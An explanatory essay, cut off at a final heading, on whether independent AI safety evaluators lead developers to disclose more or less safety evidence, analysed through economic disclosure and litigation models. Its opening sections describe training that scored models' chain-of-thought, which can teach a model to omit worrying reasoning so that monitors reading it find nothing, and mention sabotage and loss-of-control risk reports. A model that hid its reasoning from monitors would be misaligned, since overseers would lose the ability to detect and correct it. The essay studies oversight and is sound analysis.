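# How independent evaluators of AI safety affect what developers disclose about their own systems

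## The question and the parties

AI safety evaluators test and study AI systems to find out whether they could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. The companies that train the most capable systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, do much of this work themselves and publish part of the results, usually in a "system card" released with a new model. Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test these systems independently, and private groups do similar work.

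Tests by outside evaluators may change what developers disclose about their own tests. A regulator, the public body that must decide whether a system is safe enough, might get more or less evidence from developers once a neutral evaluator is at work. This matters because an evaluator can only partly replace the developer as a source of evidence.

### What an outsider cannot see

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and know it earlier. They add that some of what developers' staff know would be hard to pass on even if the law required it. An outsider can question the finished model and grade its answers, but needs the company's records to learn how the model came to be that way.

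Training errors are a good example. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and this text is useful for spotting signs that a model is about to misbehave. Its reliability depends on how the developer trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring program has access to the reasoning as well as the result, training can teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which may mean leaving out whatever would look bad. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to scoring code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

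If an outside tester reads thousands of these reasoning texts and finds nothing alarming, there may be nothing alarming to find, or training may have taught the model not to write it down. The texts would look much the same either way, and only someone who knows about the training error would have reason to take the second possibility seriously.

Anthropic was slow to notice the error. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a few person-hours of checking should have caught it in the earlier models, though it labels this as speculation. OpenAI has reported a similar mistake in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found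 the mistake after building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs. A regulator can therefore lack this kind of evidence because the developer is withholding it or because nobody at the developer has looked for it.

Internal incidents raise the same difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, includes them in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its proposal on what the public needs to know about AI development inside companies. Abandoned tests are harder still, because if a developer starts a test, dislikes the early results and drops it, no outsider has any reason to ask for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

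Better access helps evaluators, but they still rely partly on what developers tell them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks, and adds that deeper access may raise security concerns for developers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the published version omitted details of the checklist, but that no redaction affected the conclusions.

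### Safety evidence and the safety case

Safety evidence means test results, incident records, analyses and arguments that bear on whether an AI system is safe. It can be unfavorable, such as a log of the training error above, or favorable, such as a test that the model passed.

Regulators cannot tell from such material alone what to conclude, and the safety case is one answer to that problem. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In industries that rely on them, engineers keep the document up to date from early development until they take the system out of service.

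Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch one for an AI model:

- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and a second AI system flags suspicious use to staff.
- The objectives set out what "safe enough" means. The sketch requires the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million.
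- The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. Here the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm, even if it tried.
- The evidence supports each step, with test reports, the results of expert consultations, and findings from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. This gives the work to the party that knows most about the system, but it also asks that party to argue for its own product. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* goes further, arguing that people who set out to show that a model is safe will tend to reason like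 advocates. It proposes instead a "risk report" that compiles the strongest evidence in both directions, but concedes that a company that only has to report on risk no longer has to show that going ahead is safe.

### Who chooses, who pays, who reads the report

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the system or checks the developer's evidence. Checking can consist mostly of reading the developer's documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, assesses Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of that argument.

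A state-commissioned evaluator works for a public authority, which chooses it, pays it and receives its reports. Depending on the country, the evaluator gets access through the law or through an agreement with the developer. The developer cannot dismiss the evaluator for an unwelcome finding but may be able to limit what the evaluator can examine.

A developer that hires an auditor chooses and pays the auditor, agrees the terms of access by contract, and receives the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, contracts for non-public access are currently written case by case, outsiders rarely see their terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. They favour a private auditing industry but want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

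The three main public evaluators are currently in the UK, the US and the EU. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Department of Commerce, does similar testing by agreement with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a regulator but can also evaluate general-purpose models and bring in outside experts to do so.

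Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American bodies found safety problems in pre-release tests and that the developers then fixed them. This supports outside testing, but it is weaker evidence about disclosure, because nobody knows whether the developers would have found and reported the same problems on their own.

Some evaluators fit neither description. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage). When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

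### Five decisions

"Disclosure" sounds like one act. A developer actually makes at least five decisions that an evaluator could change:

1. Whether to run a test at all.
2. Whether to submit anything to the regulator.
3. Which results to select. Showing the favourable ones and withholding the rest is selective disclosure.
4. How candid to make the argument that goes with the results, including its weak points.
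5. How much access to grant the evaluator, whether to models, records or staff.

Evaluators can gain much more access to a company's systems while the company keeps control over much of what the public learns. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning texts, and a wide range of non-public information. METR says this access was more direct than in earlier outside evaluations. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact non-public information about itself or leave the pilot silently before approving any disclosure. METR says that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that its need for good working relations with the companies affected these judgement calls.

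Giving evaluators more access could make staff less candid. Redwood Research would ideally like an outside team to work inside each company, with an employee's access, and write the risk report. But Redwood acknowledges in its post that staff might then share less with one another, for fear that a worrying finding would end up in a report that makes the company look bad. This is a guess with no data behind it, but it deserves some weight because it comes from people who support the arrangement.

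The amount a company submits may also not reflect how much it tests. The same post predicts that a focus on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. If so, the regulator would receive a longer file from a company that had investigated less, and counting pages or test results would be misleading.

### More evidence or less

Crowding out occurs when an evaluator's presence causes developers to produce or submit less evidence, and crowding in occurs when it causes them to produce or submit more. Both definitions compare what a developer does with what it would have done without an evaluator, which nobody observes. A company that publishes more in 2026 than in 2023 may be responding to an evaluator, a new law, or the increased danger of its models.

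An evaluator can crowd out some of a developer's disclosure and still leave the regulator with more test results. Suppose a developer would submit ten results on its own. If an evaluator adds four and the developer cuts back to eight, the regulator has twelve. If the developer cuts back to five, the regulator has only nine. Counting results this way assumes that tests are interchangeable, but often they are not. Four more tests of a finished model, for example, do not make up for one missing report on a training error.

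Independent testing may crowd out developers' own testing. Tests take money and staff time, and a bad result can delay a product or turn up later in a lawsuit. If a public body is going to test the system anyway, the developer's own test adds less to what the regulator will know, so the developer has less reason to pay for it. The developer can also point to the evaluator's clean result as though it settled whether the system is safe. None of this requires bad faith, since a safety team with a fixed budget might reasonably leave biological risks to a government laboratory that understands them better and spend its own time elsewhere.

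The case for crowding in begins with developers' expectation that the facts will come out anyway. A developer gains little by hiding a flaw it expects an evaluator to find, and loses credibility if the evaluator reports it first, so it does better to disclose the flaw with an explanation and a fix. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate independent review may also invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They add that without credible checks, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, so a trusted evaluator gives the careful company a commercial reason to produce evidence.

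OpenAI's report on its training mistake is a small example of crowding in. Redwood Research reviewed an early draft and could not assess some key claims because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. It still left out the scale of the training, which is commercially sensitive and which Redwood considered the most important omission. Redwood concluded that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed selective reporting. OpenAI had also invited Redwood to review the draft, and a company may behave differently with an evaluator it did not choose.

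Much of the disagreement between the two expectations depends on how much of what the developer knows an outside evaluator could also discover. If an evaluator would probably find a flaw, hiding it is pointless and the case for crowding in is strong. The threat of discovery is weak when the evidence is in training records that no outsider will see. It also matters whether the evidence exists yet, because fear of exposure is a reason to disclose a result the developer already has, but can equally be a reason not to run the test that would produce one. Both expectations could therefore be right about the same company, for different decisions.

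### What kinds of evidence bear on this

No published study appears to measure either effect directly among AI developers, so any answer has to draw on several kinds of indirect evidence. Game-theoretic models, in which the developer, the evaluator and the regulator each respond to the others' incentives, can show when crowding out would occur. Some of these models concern evidence a developer already holds, and others concern the decision to produce it. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about costs, penalties and what the evaluator can discover, and a proof cannot establish whether those assumptions fit OpenAI or Anthropic.

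Experiments can test some of the assumptions on real people. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a change in behaviour to the evaluator. But a laboratory subject's choice about whether to reveal a number for a few dollars is very different from a company's decision about whether to delay a product worth billions.

Courts, medical research, finance, pollution control and aviation have the high stakes that laboratory experiments lack, and long experience of parties who know more than the officials judging them. But comparisons are difficult. Reforms often come in bundles, so a new inspector may arrive together with new penalties, which makes the inspector's effect hard to isolate. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than looking for a dangerous ability that a model may or may not have.

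The rules and the record for AI itself concern the right companies and technology, but they cover only a few years and a handful of developers, with no comparable group that faced no evaluator. The record also contains only what developers chose or had to disclose, so it doesn't show which tests nobody ran.

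## Models of disclosing evidence already held

In the simplest model, a developer already has a test result and must decide whether to show it to the regulator. The result is verifiable evidence, meaning the developer can hide it but cannot falsify it. Economists built these models for companies and their investors, so the original papers usually have a firm's manager in place of the developer, a stock market that sets a price in place of the regulator, and a financial analyst in place of the evaluator. The reasoning also applies to AI developers as long as the developer wants the regulator to think well of its system and the regulator draws sensible conclusions from silence as well as from disclosure.

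### Unravelling

Suppose a system's safety, v, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The developer knows v, and the regulator knows this. The developer gains in proportion to how safe the regulator believes the system is.

If every developer keeps quiet, the regulator has no evidence and assumes the average, 0.5. A developer whose system is at 0.8 does better to disclose its result, as does every other developer above 0.5. The regulator can then infer that a silent developer is between 0 and 0.5, so it assumes 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better to disclose, which lowers the estimate for the silent ones to 0.125, and so on until everyone but the very worst has disclosed. Both sides can work through these steps before anyone submits anything, so no time has to pass between them.

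Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Quigley and Walther (2017), in a draft of *Inside and outside information*, sum up the investors' reasoning as "no news is bad news".

Unravelling requires a regulator that knows the evidence exists and a developer that loses nothing by disclosing it, and neither condition is safe to assume for AI. If unravelling did work for AI, regulators would already see every result that developers hold, and an evaluator could only add results that developers lack.

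### Two reasons for silence

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped the assumption that the developer always has evidence. A developer may have none because it never ran the test or because, like OpenAI before it built its detector, it hasn't noticed the problem, and it can't prove that it has none. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result.

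Let q be the chance that the developer holds evidence, and suppose it discloses whenever v is above some threshold t. A silent developer is then in one of two positions. With probability 1 − q it has no evidence, and its system is on average at 0.5. With probability qt it has evidence and is hiding it, and its system lies somewhere between 0 and t, on average at t/2. The regulator's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

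[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Rearranging gives

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

With q = 0.5, the threshold t is 0.414. A developer with evidence discloses it if v is above 0.414 and hides it otherwise, and the regulator treats a silent developer as if its v were 0.414. Half of developers hold evidence and 59% of those disclose it, so the regulator learns v only 29% of the time. Developers hide less as the regulator becomes surer that the evidence exists. The threshold falls to 0.24 at q = 0.9, and at q = 1 unravelling returns and every developer discloses.

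Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) gives the other explanation, that disclosure is costly. Suppose the regulator knows that the developer has evidence, but disclosing it costs c, in the same units as v. A developer at the threshold t does equally well by disclosing, which yields t − c, or by staying silent, which yields t/2, so t = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent. The regulator still thinks badly of them, estimating their v at 0.1, but a developer at 0.15 would raise that estimate by only 0.05 if it disclosed, which is less than the cost. For an AI company the cost might be staff time or the loss of a trade secret, such as the training scale that OpenAI withheld.

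*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that disclosure responds very differently to market conditions depending on why firms are silent. The paper adds that the reason is sometimes visible, since a firm that redacts part of a contract evidently has the information. Similarly, a redacted passage in a METR report shows that there is something to ask about. It is much harder to tell why a company has never mentioned training errors.

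Both models assume the firm already has the evidence. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) find that if the firm must first acquire the evidence, the audience can benefit when the firm has to pay to certify it.

### Adding an evaluator

The next version of the model returns to free disclosure, with half of developers holding evidence, and adds an evaluator that reports after the developer has chosen whether to disclose. If the evaluator publishes v, the regulator learns it whether or not the developer disclosed it. The developer's choice therefore matters only when the evaluator reports nothing, and q in the equation becomes the probability that the developer holds evidence given that the evaluator has reported nothing.

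Suppose the evaluator works from the developer's own records, so it finds v half the time when the developer has it and never otherwise. Out of 100 developers, 50 hold evidence, and the evaluator exposes 25 of them. Of the remaining 75, 25 hold evidence, so q falls to 1/3. The regulator now has more reason to believe that a silent developer has no evidence, so the threshold rises to 0.449. A developer with v = 0.43 would have disclosed without an evaluator but now stays silent.

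An evaluator that finds evidence only when the developer has none has the opposite effect. If it succeeds half the time, it removes 25 of the 50 developers without evidence. Of the remaining 75, 50 hold evidence, so q rises to 2/3 and the threshold falls to 0.366. If the evaluator is equally likely to succeed whether or not the developer holds evidence, it removes 25 from each group and the threshold does not change.

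| Evaluator | q | Threshold t | Developer discloses | v becomes public | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.414 | 29% | 29% | 0.057 |
| Finds half of what the developer holds | 0.33 | 0.449 | 28% | 39% | 0.051 |
| Finds half of what the developer lacks | 0.67 | 0.366 | 32% | 57% | 0.033 |
| Finds half of everything | 0.50 | 0.414 | 29% | 65% | 0.029 |

The last column is the average squared gap between v and the regulator's estimate of it. Crowding out in the second row is small. The evaluator exposes 25 in 100 developers, about 11 of which would have hidden their results, but the regulator loses one or two disclosures it would otherwise have had.

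Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, prove the general version. They allow almost any distribution of v and give the evaluator two success rates, one for when the developer holds the evidence and one for when it doesn't. Introducing an evaluator crowds out disclosure if the first rate is higher than the second, and crowds it in if the second is higher. For an evaluator that is already at work and becomes more thorough, the test is whether this ratio rises:

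(1 − success rate when the developer lacks the evidence) / (1 − success rate when the developer holds it)

When the ratio goes up, a failure to find anything has become a stronger sign that the developer has nothing, so silence is safer.

Frenkel and colleagues show that an evaluator that searches independently affects disclosure if there is sometimes nothing to find, unlike in the last row of the table, where it has no effect. When the evaluator finds nothing, the regulator thinks it more likely that there was nothing to find, and hence that the developer has nothing either. Suppose there is something to find three times in four, the evaluator finds it in half of those cases, and developers still hold evidence half the time overall. Then q falls to 0.4 and the threshold rises to about 0.44, even though neither party's search affects the other's.

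Whether outside evaluators lead AI developers to disclose more or less probably depends on the type of evidence. Frenkel and colleagues expect outside information to crowd out a firm's own disclosure of things like clinical trials and drilling results, which an outsider is very unlikely to learn if the firm itself doesn't know them. Training logs and internal incidents look similar. A dangerous ability in a finished model is different, because an evaluator can find one that the developer never looked for. An evaluator that concentrates on such abilities could lead developers to disclose more about that kind of risk, though perhaps not about their training records.

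A regulator's private expertise may also encourage disclosure. Banerjee and colleagues find that when the market is unsure whether a firm is informed, investors with more precise private information are better at detecting that it is, which gives managers with bad news more reason to disclose.

### Why the regulator still gains

Frenkel and colleagues prove that a more successful evaluator always reduces the average squared error, whether disclosure rises or falls. It also narrows the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell the firm's shares. That gap tends to be wide when some traders know more than others.

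The proof relies on the fact that the developers who stop disclosing are those just above the old threshold. By construction, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer equals the threshold, so its estimates for these developers are only slightly off. When a developer at 0.43 stops disclosing, for example, the regulator estimates 0.449. Meanwhile, the evaluator exposes systems at 0.05 and 0.2 that the regulator would have estimated at 0.414. The extra reports therefore improve the regulator's estimates much more than a small shift in the threshold worsens them.

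The proof doesn't establish that v becomes public more often. It does in the example, but it could become public less often if many systems were just above the old threshold, since a slight rise in the threshold would then lead many developers to stop disclosing. The regulator would still be better informed on average, because its estimates for those developers' systems would be nearly right. This is another reason to be wary of counting submissions.

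Several of the assumptions are doubtful for AI. One is that the evaluator publishes everything it finds, whereas the companies in METR's pilot could redact non-public information about themselves. Others are that disclosure is free and that the developer faces no penalty for hiding a result that the evaluator then publishes. Frenkel and colleagues show that adding such a penalty produces more disclosure, though never full disclosure. But *No news is good news* (2016) finds that the threat of lawsuits over hidden bad news can make firms disclose less good news, because silence starts to look favourable.

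The evidence is also a single number, so a regulator can see at once if it's missing. A safety file can contain many tests, so a developer can submit forty and leave out another, and the regulator may not notice. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) comes closer to this situation. It models a hedge fund manager with a long record of good and bad results, who chooses how far back to show investors. The manager prefers to show longer records, even though length has no value in itself, and will sometimes show a record that looks worse than the best one available. The manager also does worse the more evidence investors expect there to be. A regulator that knew how many tests a developer had run would presumably benefit in the same way.

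### When disclosure has a price

The reassuring part of the result no longer holds when disclosure lowers the developer's payoff. Suppose again that the regulator knows the developer has evidence, that disclosing it lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, and that developers with v below 0.2 stay silent when there is no evaluator. Suppose also that an evaluator is then introduced, which finds and publishes v half the time, whatever v is.

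If a developer stays silent, there is an even chance that the evaluator will publish the result at no cost to the developer. Paying to disclose makes a difference only in the other half of cases, so the benefit is halved and the disclosure threshold doubles to 0.4. The regulator still learns v 80% of the time, as it did without the evaluator, because developers now disclose in only 60% of cases and the evaluator finds v in half of the rest. But the regulator is worse off. When it hears nothing about a system, v could be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, rather than between 0 and 0.2, so its average squared error is four times as large.

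Timing makes a big difference here. If the developer can wait for the evaluator's report before deciding, it can no longer stay silent in the hope that the evaluator will spare it the cost of disclosure. The threshold returns to 0.2, and the regulator learns v 90% of the time. Frenkel and colleagues point out that the order hardly matters when disclosure is free.

The 2017 draft by Quigley and Walther contains a more dramatic version, in which the receivers face a yes-or-no decision. They are investors who either keep lending to a bank or run. The bank knows its own value and can prove it at a small cost, but it must decide whether to do so before the result of a public test of uncertain accuracy comes out. Approval of an AI system is also often a yes-or-no decision, so the model is worth working through with a regulator in place of the investors.

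Suppose the regulator approves a system only if it expects v to be at least 0.6, so with no information it refuses everyone. Disclosure costs a tenth of what approval is worth. Without a test, every developer at 0.6 or above discloses and the regulator makes no mistakes. Now suppose there is a test whose score can be off by up to 0.23 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Every developer at 0.6 or above can still find it worthwhile to disclose, because even a perfect system has a 13% chance of a score that a system below 0.6 could also get.

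If the test improves slightly, so that the error is at most 0.22, the risk for a perfect system drops to 9%. That is less than the cost of disclosing, so its developer stays quiet. Once the very best developers are quiet, a silent developer with a high score looks better than it used to. Slightly weaker developers then stay quiet too, which makes silence look better still, and this continues until everyone above about 0.84 is silent. An improvement of 0.01 in the test has led roughly two in five of the developers that used to disclose to stop. The regulator used to approve no systems that fall short, but now it approves some, which make up between 2% and 3% of all the systems it judges.

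Quigley and Walther call this "reverse unraveling". They prove that these sudden drops are a general feature of the yes-or-no model under fairly mild conditions, and that a more informative test can leave the receiver worse informed overall. Away from the drops, better outside information tends to reduce disclosure when the receiver starts out pessimistic and increase it when the receiver starts out optimistic. A regulator that presumes a system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise is a pessimistic receiver.

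There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this result to AI. First, in the model, every good developer discloses fully when there is no test, and AI regulators have never had anything close to that. Second, the model assumes that the developer must decide what to disclose before seeing the test result. Quigley and Walther defend this assumption for banks, since investors may run before a bank can prepare and audit its figures, but they accept that good banks would have more reason to disclose if they could respond afterwards. An AI regulator can usually wait a few weeks, so it could tell developers that it will consider further evidence after the evaluator reports.

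### Tests designed to keep firms quiet

In *Inside and Outside Information*, the published version of their work, Quigley and Walther (2024) study a regulator that designs a test of a firm's quality, knowing that the firm can also disclose its own evidence. They conclude that the best policy is "public speech and private silence", which the regulator achieves with tests that leave firms with no reason to disclose. The regulator therefore wants firms to stay silent, whereas their silence was a problem for the regulator in the work discussed so far.

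An example with banks shows why a regulator might disclose only part of what it knows. Suppose there are 50 strong banks worth 0.8 each and 50 weak ones worth 0.3 each, and investors keep lending only to banks they expect to be worth at least 0.6. If investors can't tell the banks apart, they expect each to be worth 0.55 and run on all of them. With full information, they run on the 50 weak ones. But a regulator could design a test that passes every strong bank and 33 of the weak ones. The 83 banks that pass are worth just over 0.6 on average, so investors keep lending to all of them.

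Passing a stress test protects weak banks only if strong banks keep their own figures private. If strong banks publish them, investors will know that any bank that passed and said nothing is weak. Quigley and Walther's 2017 draft describes the silence of strong banks as a kind of insurance for weak ones, which would otherwise face a run. *Stress tests and information disclosure* makes the related argument that a regulator may need to reveal something to stop a market from breaking down, but that revealing too much destroys banks' opportunities to share risk. In that model, the best policy is to disclose nothing in normal times and part of the information in bad times.

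The argument depends on the regulator wanting to protect weak banks from well-informed investors. An AI regulator is in the investors' position, because it has to decide whether to trust the system. With the same numbers, the 33 weak banks correspond to 33 AI systems that fall short of the standard but get approved anyway, and the people they might harm gain nothing from the insurance. The bank regulator also chooses how much its test reveals, so it need not worry if banks disclose nothing. An AI evaluator, however, may never see training records that a developer withholds.

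A regulator could reasonably prefer that the public see a short verdict from the evaluator rather than a detailed report from the developer, because publishing exactly how a system helped to plan an attack could do harm. The regulator would still need to see the detailed report.

Quigley and Walther did not intend the argument to apply everywhere. In their 2017 draft, they write that full transparency is best in some markets, such as the one for used cars, and that policymakers there should avoid crowding out disclosure, which can mean releasing very little outside information. An AI regulator looks much more like a used-car buyer than a bank regulator trying to prevent a run. Even so, this is a weak argument for less independent testing of AI, because less testing helps only if developers would then disclose nearly everything. A regulator that can't tell which developers have evidence has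 little reason to expect that.

Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024), in *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, consider a supervisor that wants evidence from speculators, whose trades move the prices of banks' securities. They find that the best test is coarse and lenient. Speculators have an incentive to identify bad banks that passed by mistake, so the market helps to correct that error, but not the error of failing a good bank. An AI evaluator should be careful about copying this, because a developer whose system passed by mistake has an incentive to leave the mistake uncorrected. Leniency makes sense only if someone else has both the means and the motive to find such mistakes.

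### Evaluators that may be wrong

In most of these models, the evaluator's report is either correct or absent. Real tests of AI systems can be wrong, for instance because the tester failed to bring out an ability the model has. Frenkel and colleagues (2020) briefly considered an imprecise evaluator and found that "crowding out" may no longer describe what happens, since a more active evaluator can make firms disclose less when it reports nothing and more when it reports something.

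In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, a 2024 draft by Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, an outside report always arrives, but it may be accurate or pure noise, and the audience can't tell which. In the main version of the model, the report can be accurate only if the firm holds the evidence. The firm sees the report only after deciding whether to disclose.

In the running example, if a report is accurate whenever the developer has evidence and meaningless otherwise, the developer discloses only evidence above 0.5, compared with 0.414 without a report. Silence becomes more attractive because a regulator that concludes the report is false also concludes that the developer has no evidence to withhold, and goes back to assuming the average.

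The draft shows that if the report is accurate only some of the time, developers hide bad results, disclose very good ones, and disclose those in between some of the time, more often the better they are. A single cut-off, with everything above it disclosed and everything below it hidden, would not be stable. If the report showed a result just above the cut-off and the developer disclosed nothing, the regulator would infer that the report was false, since a developer with that result would have disclosed it. The regulator would then conclude that the developer was probably uninformed and raise its estimate. A developer whose result was just above the cut-off would therefore do better to stay quiet and let the regulator mistake an accurate report for a false one.

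Overall, the developer discloses less than it would with no outside report. Frenkel and colleagues showed in 2020 that the audience was still better informed, but they do not show that here. They note only that less disclosure need not mean less information, because the report also adds information.

These results depend on the report being more accurate when the developer holds the evidence. If the report is equally accurate whether or not the developer holds the evidence, an equilibrium with a single threshold is possible again. There is also a single threshold if the developer sees the report before choosing whether to disclose, and that threshold depends on the report's content. A more favorable report makes the developer disclose less, up to the point where the regulator assumes that an unconfirmed report is false and ignores it.

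The main version fits training records and internal incidents fairly well, because an outsider is unlikely to be right about them if the developer knows nothing. It fits tests of a finished model less well, because the evaluator's accuracy there depends mostly on its own skill. Where it fits, a regulator should be suspicious of a very favorable outside report that the developer has done nothing to confirm, because a developer with a result that good would normally have disclosed it.

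## Models of producing new evidence

A developer must decide whether to pay for a test before knowing the result. The closest models of this decision come from the economics of litigation, where each side pays for its own expert witnesses and the judge can sometimes appoint a neutral one. The judge corresponds to the regulator, a party's hired expert to the developer's own test, and the court-appointed expert to the independent evaluator.

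### Paying for expert evidence

Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, models a lawsuit in which either the plaintiff or the defendant is in the right. The judge initially believes the defendant is in the right with probability µ. Each party can secretly consult one expert at a cost c. The expert obtains a result with probability e, and that result points to the party in the right with probability p > 1/2. Conditional on which party is in the right, the two experts' results are independent. The results are verifiable evidence, and each party wants to win whether or not it is in the right. Winning is worth 1, so c is a share of the value of winning.

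The judge considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she rules for whichever party is more likely to be in the right. Kim assumes that µ lies between 1 − p and p, so a single result is enough to change the judge's mind.

Each party shows a result that helps it and hides one that doesn't. If only one party shows a result, that party wins. If both do, the results cancel out and the judge goes back to µ.

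When neither party shows anything, the judge's conclusion depends on who she thinks has consulted an expert. If she thinks that neither did, or that both did, she stays at µ. If she thinks that only the plaintiff did, she suspects it of hiding a bad result, and the probability that the defendant is in the right rises to

µ(1 − e + ep) / [µ(1 − e + ep) + (1 − µ)(1 − e + e(1 − p))]

Here 1 − e + ep is the probability that the plaintiff has nothing to show when the defendant is in the right, either because the expert found nothing or because the result favoured the defendant. The last bracket is the corresponding probability when the plaintiff is in the right. With µ = 0.6 and e = p = 0.8, the formula gives 0.78, so the plaintiff's silence lowers the probability that it is in the right from 0.40 to 0.22.

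In Kim's terms, a party bears the burden of proof if it loses when nobody presents evidence. The burden comes from the judge's beliefs, not from a legal rule, so her expectations can create it. Suppose the plaintiff starts with a 60% chance of being in the right. If the judge expects it to have consulted an expert and it presents no evidence, that chance falls to 39% and it loses. Similarly, a regulator that expected developers to test their systems could put the burden on a developer even if it initially considered the system probably safe.

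The party with the burden of proof has the most reason to pay for an expert. With µ = 0.6 again, a plaintiff who presents no evidence loses, so an expert is worth the probability of a favourable result, which is 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.352. The defendant wins if neither party presents evidence, so it needs an expert only to cancel out the plaintiff's evidence. An expert is therefore worth 0.102 to the defendant if the plaintiff has consulted one, and nothing otherwise. If an expert costs more than 0.352, neither party consults one. If the cost is between 0.102 and 0.352, only the plaintiff does, and if it is below 0.102, both do.

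### When the judge appoints an expert

Kim compares this system with one in which only the judge can consult experts, up to two of them and at the same cost. The judge's expert has no reason to hide anything, but the judge values an expert less than the plaintiff does. With the same numbers, an expert finds for the plaintiff correctly 25.6% of the time and wrongly 9.6% of the time. The plaintiff gains from both kinds of finding, so the two rates add up to the 0.352 above. The judge gains from correct findings but loses from wrong ones, so an expert is worth only 0.16 to her. If an expert costs 0.25, the plaintiff would pay for one but the judge would not.

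This is Kim's main argument for letting the parties pay, but it depends on the judge valuing a correct decision as much as a party values winning. An AI regulator deciding on a system that could kill many people might value a correct decision far more than the developer values approval, and would then pay for tests that the developer would not.

With one expert, the judge makes the wrong decision 24% of the time, whether she or a party hires the expert. The plaintiff hides only results that favour the defendant, and the judge rules for the defendant whether or not she sees them, so hiding evidence does no harm. With two experts it does, and the judge is wrong 22% of the time if the parties hire them and 19% of the time if she does. For example, if the plaintiff's expert finds nothing and the defendant hides a result that favours the plaintiff, the judge rules for the defendant.

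The limit of one expert per party also matters. Kim quotes a legal scholar's description of a litigant who informally consults a dozen experts, keeps five and puts forward the most helpful one. A plaintiff in the wrong who could secretly consult five experts like those in the example would get at least one favourable result 58% of the time, compared with 16% for a single expert. A developer that can easily rerun a test with slightly different prompts or settings is in a similar position.

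Governments' approach to AI is closer to a court appointing a neutral expert in addition to the parties' own experts. Kim and Koh (2020), in *Court-appointed experts and accuracy in adversarial litigation*, find that the court's expert weakens the parties' incentive to supply expert evidence (crowding out), but that the judge still has more information overall and makes fewer mistakes.

The parties may also change the kind of expert they hire. In *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* (Kim, 2016), each party chooses between a neutral expert, who reports every result, and a biased one, who hides unfavourable results. A party with the burden of proof has no reason to prefer the biased expert. It loses unless it presents a favourable result, so hiding an unfavourable one doesn't help, and a biased expert cannot invent a favourable one. Biased experts are more useful to a party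 that can win without presenting evidence.

Kim and Yoon (2019), in *Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation*, find that when a court appoints its own expert, the parties hire biased experts and distort evidence more often, although the judge makes fewer mistakes. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator could make a developer's submissions less candid even if their number stayed the same.

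### A developer and an evaluator

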